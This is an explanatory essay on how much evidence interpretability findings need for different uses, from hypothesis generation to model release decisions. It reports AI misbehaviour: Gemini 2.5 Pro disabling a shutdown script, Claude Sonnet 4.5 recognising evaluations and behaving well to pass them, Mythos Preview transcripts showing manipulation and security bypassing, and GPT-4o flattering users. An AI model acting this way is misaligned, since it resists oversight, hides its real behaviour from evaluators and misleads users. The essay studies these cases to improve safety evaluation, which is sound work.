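If following up a lead takes a researcher one day and missing a good lead wastes nine, the threshold for following up is 10 per cent. A claim that starts at 20 per cent is therefore worth following up before anyone has tested it. If releasing a dangerous model would do 999 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the threshold for the claim that the model is safe is 99.9 per cent. Each independent test in the example multiplied the odds by four, so reaching that threshold from 20 per cent would take six passes. If the tests shared the artefact described there, they could not reach the threshold however many the model passed.

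Nobody knows these costs exactly, and a developer has options between releasing a model and withholding it, such as limiting who can use it. But the ratio of the costs clearly differs a great deal between uses.

| Use | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses | Days spent testing a bad idea | A real mechanism that nobody looks for |
| Improving a model | A useless change, or damage to other abilities | A fault that remains, or a more expensive repair |
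| Claiming a mechanism | Further research built on an error | Slower progress towards a correct account |
| Releasing a model, on the claim that it is safe | Harm to users or the public | Delay, and the loss of the model's benefits |

A hypothesis can be valuable even if it later needs correcting. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) reports that research on induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a state-space alternative to the transformer. Traditional state-space models had lacked a comparable mechanism for using context. Later ablations weakened the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models, but the idea had still been useful to designers.

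Someone trying to improve a model can also tolerate a doubtful explanation, because they can measure the changed model. The main risk is that they measure only what they meant to improve. For a scientific claim about mechanism, the explanation is the result, so a successful edit cannot replace it. Both accounts of how networks combine permutations had passed peer review, and it took a third study to determine what each had got right.

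In a release decision, clearing a model takes stronger evidence than raising an alarm about it. An SAE feature with an uncertain label, like the "deception" feature discussed earlier, may be good enough to raise an alarm but not to clear a model, since checking a false alarm only takes the time to read a transcript.

### Success at a task as the test

Researchers can test whether a finding is good enough for a given use by trying to use it. Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind argued for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which explains why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They advise researchers to pick a real goal, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers, and then a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. A good proxy task is one where success would convince the researcher that they had made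 progress toward the real goal.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged progress largely by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations using few active features. But they could not tell what a given reconstruction error implied about how useful SAEs were. They learned more by testing the prediction that a probe built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction was mostly wrong. They still consider SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for, but have made SAE research a lower priority.

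They also recommend starting with the simplest methods. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not examine any activations, so the evidence was enough to show that a clearer instruction fixes the behaviour, but not what had happened inside the model.

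Orgad and colleagues want the whole field to adopt a similar standard. They call a study actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They rate each study on how precisely it specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions, and on how well anyone has tested whether the action works. They object to "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with each other and not with ordinary alternatives such as prompting. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

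Nanda's team cares about preparing for artificial general intelligence, while Orgad and colleagues also value better performance and more useful explanations for people such as doctors. An accurate explanation is not enough for those users, because they may not understand it or it may not improve their decisions.

Both proposals leave room for exploration. Nanda's team suggests exploring for a fixed period, typically a couple of weeks, and then looking for a task on which the insight helps. The team is more demanding about research on toy models and GPT-2 small, where it thinks researchers can too easily study quirks that will not carry over to frontier models. By that standard, the indirect object circuit matters mainly for what it teaches about methods. David Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Nanda's team agrees that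 part of the field should work this way but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

### Success for the wrong reason

Joshi and colleagues reply that success at a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed at the proxy but fail at the real goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every lie told without one.

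Findings and methods that hold up in one setting can fail in another. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Kissane and colleagues, who trained SAEs on one model and used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests. The feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Joshi and colleagues add that edits to a model's factual knowledge can stop working when someone rephrases the question. They accept that methods with such weaknesses may be good enough for exploration, but argue that anyone deploying a model where safety is critical has to ask why a method works and when it will stop working.

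Nanda's team already advises researchers to look for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. Those experiments would often separate the rival explanations too, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears. The remaining disagreement is about how to find the conditions under which a method will fail. Someone who knows that the lie detector responds to explicit admissions can predict that it will miss a silent lie, but someone who knows only its benchmark score may not think to test for one.

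### Losing to a simpler method

An interpretability method can also succeed at a task and still not be worth using if a simpler method does better. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares an SAE with two simple methods on a network trained for neutrino physics. For one task, predicting errors in an event's reconstructed angle, a linear probe trained on labeled examples reached an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the study's validation criteria.

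The probe had the advantage of combining all the network's activations and being trained on the labels. The result therefore favours the probe for predicting a known quantity, but is weak evidence about whether an SAE helps people discover unknown ones. The other simple method was principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation without labels. Its tenth component captured much the same structure as the SAE had found, which was related to data quality and brightness. This is evidence that the structure is in the network, but also that an older method could have found it.

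For steering, the best-known comparison is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that asks a model to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, such as baseball. An AI judge scores the text from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score for each text is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept).

A fluent text that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and one that leaves the concept out scores 0. Prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods on this test, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly.

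Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the original test underestimated SAEs. They matched each feature to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of using labels written by a language model. With these new labels, steering with SAE features worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still worse than prompting.

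They also discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well, kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, and tuned the edit strength separately for each, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. The LoRA score came from AxBench, so the two methods steered towards different sets of concepts. The result is good evidence that a well-chosen SAE feature can steer effectively, but weaker evidence that an SAE will contain a good feature for whatever concept an engineer needs.

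The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) contrasts two studies of SAE-based classifiers. One compared them with a classifier that read only the last token's activations, and the SAEs did well. The other added a stronger baseline that combined activations from all the tokens, and much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared. The studies also differed in other ways, so the baseline may not explain all of the disagreement.

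A simple baseline matters most when someone wants to improve a model or detect a known property, and is largely irrelevant to a claim about mechanism. For example, prompting a model to write about baseball works well but does not explain how the model represents baseball.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Ordinary evaluations measure what a model does. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations could also count as evaluations if they were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they connect each standard with a use. A developer repairing a known fault needs a claim that an experiment could refute. Someone looking for faulty reasoning behind correct answers needs an interpretation that holds up across runs and on unfamiliar data. Someone trying to anticipate new failures needs an interpretation that predicts where they will occur.

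They illustrate this with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires giving the doctor a gender. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. A sentence about a female doctor can distinguish these explanations, because the neuron should be active only if it responds to doctors.

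The paper grades four families of methods against the three standards. One family is concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

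No family meets all three standards. The low grade for the reproducibility of SAEs fits the finding that two SAEs trained on the same text can share fewer than half their features. The pass for probing is harder to justify, because Lee and colleagues expect a reproducible interpretation to hold on unfamiliar data, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes can fail on such data.

Grading whole families of methods also hides differences between studies. Attention patterns fail all three standards as a family, but in the parentheses experiment, researchers used the attention of certain heads to make a falsifiable and partly successful prediction about how new models would behave on unseen strings. The three standards work better when applied to a particular claim than to a method.

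### Internal evidence in a system card

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk of deploying a model, he would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected such tests to start failing eventually. He cited GPT-4o's extreme flattery of its users as an example of how problems were then being found. As far as the public knew, behavioural evidence revealed the flattery, and analysis of the model's internals played no part in finding or fixing it.

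When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0 per cent. The claim at issue was that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them, so the result did not show that it was aligned.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers examined changes in the model's representations during training, used probes to study its awareness of being evaluated, and inhibited that awareness to see how behaviour changed. Nanda's team reports that subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to roughly 8 per cent, and that SAEs did no better than simple steering for this purpose.

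Anthropic tested the intervention both in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits with several turns of conversation, so the result is less likely to reflect a quirk of one test. How much of the 8 per cent to attribute to evaluation awareness also depends on how often the model misbehaves after edits of the same size along unrelated directions. If those edits produced misbehaviour in 6 per cent of runs, for example, most of the effect would have nothing to do with recognising tests.

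Nanda's team concludes that the original tests had been measuring evaluation awareness, and that interpretability researchers partly repaired them. The evidence for the first conclusion is strong enough to warn against taking the 0 per cent at face value. But the 8 per cent figure doesn't establish how often the unedited model would misbehave when it believed a situation was real. The true rate could be higher if the edit left some of the model's suspicion in place, or lower if the edit also removed some general wariness about suspicious requests. Nanda raised a similar worry about the later experiment in which Anthropic removed directions for words such as "fake".

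Even a perfect test, in which the model didn't know it was being evaluated, would leave some uncertainty. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would misbehave in about 10,000 of a million similar conversations.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic automatically searched for training transcripts in which certain features were unusually active, at the 99th percentile. The search found cases of manipulation and of bypassing security. In one, a feature labeled as guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This use of features is sensible even though their labels may be imperfect, because people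 can read the flagged transcripts. But a 99th-percentile threshold will flag some transcripts even from a harmless model, so the number of flags is not itself evidence of danger.

A release decision combines this evidence with many other kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each claim puts the danger at only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall conclusion depends on how independent these lines of evidence are. If models can recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones could be misleading. The report lists as a limitation that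 evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also argues that the card's AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post claims that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, but not that the model is unsafe.

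Behavioural evidence can still outweigh other kinds of evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Review that continues after publication

A finding published as a hypothesis may support a safety decision years later, by which time other researchers may have corrected it. Lan and colleagues argue that peer review before publication is not enough to track these changes. Much of the useful criticism appears in forum posts, social media threads and private messages, where an auditor is unlikely to find it.

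One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and partial results too small for a paper, and others could comment on them or continue the work at any time. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might make up for the lack of career rewards for checking other people's results. The community would then debate which practices should become guidelines and revise those guidelines as evidence came in.

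The platform would also record which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each claim depends on. If one of these turned out to be wrong, the system would lower its rating of every claim that relied on it and alert anyone following those claims. For example, if a safety argument had cited induction heads as the main source of in-context learning in large models, the 2025 ablations would have triggered a warning, even if the people responsible for the argument had never read about them. Lan and colleagues suggest using AI agents to trace these connections, with people checking the results.

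Lan and colleagues point to precedents in other fields, such as the minimum information that biologists must report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Interpretability has no agreed minimum, though the rule for disclosing causal assumptions would be a candidate. Their platform is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that it would depend on active users it does not yet have.

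One objection to checklists is that they can create false assurance. A guideline might require a comparison with a null model, and a researcher could satisfy it by shuffling a probe's labels. As the experiments on BERT showed, a network with random weights could pass that test too, so passing it would not show that the trained network had learned anything. Lan and colleagues share this concern and say that guidelines should be one consideration among many, not a definitive test of quality. That helps only if reviewers also check whether a control suits the claim, and an auditor relying on the checklist may lack the expertise to do so.

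Another objection is that formal requirements would burden exploratory research and discourage unusual methods. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should be minimal and that the community should remove any that prove arbitrary. Making the requirements depend on the use would reduce the burden further. Someone posting the results of two weeks' exploration could label them as a hypothesis and describe what they tried. A developer who later wanted to cite the same finding as a reason to release a model would have to run the missing controls or pay someone else to run them.
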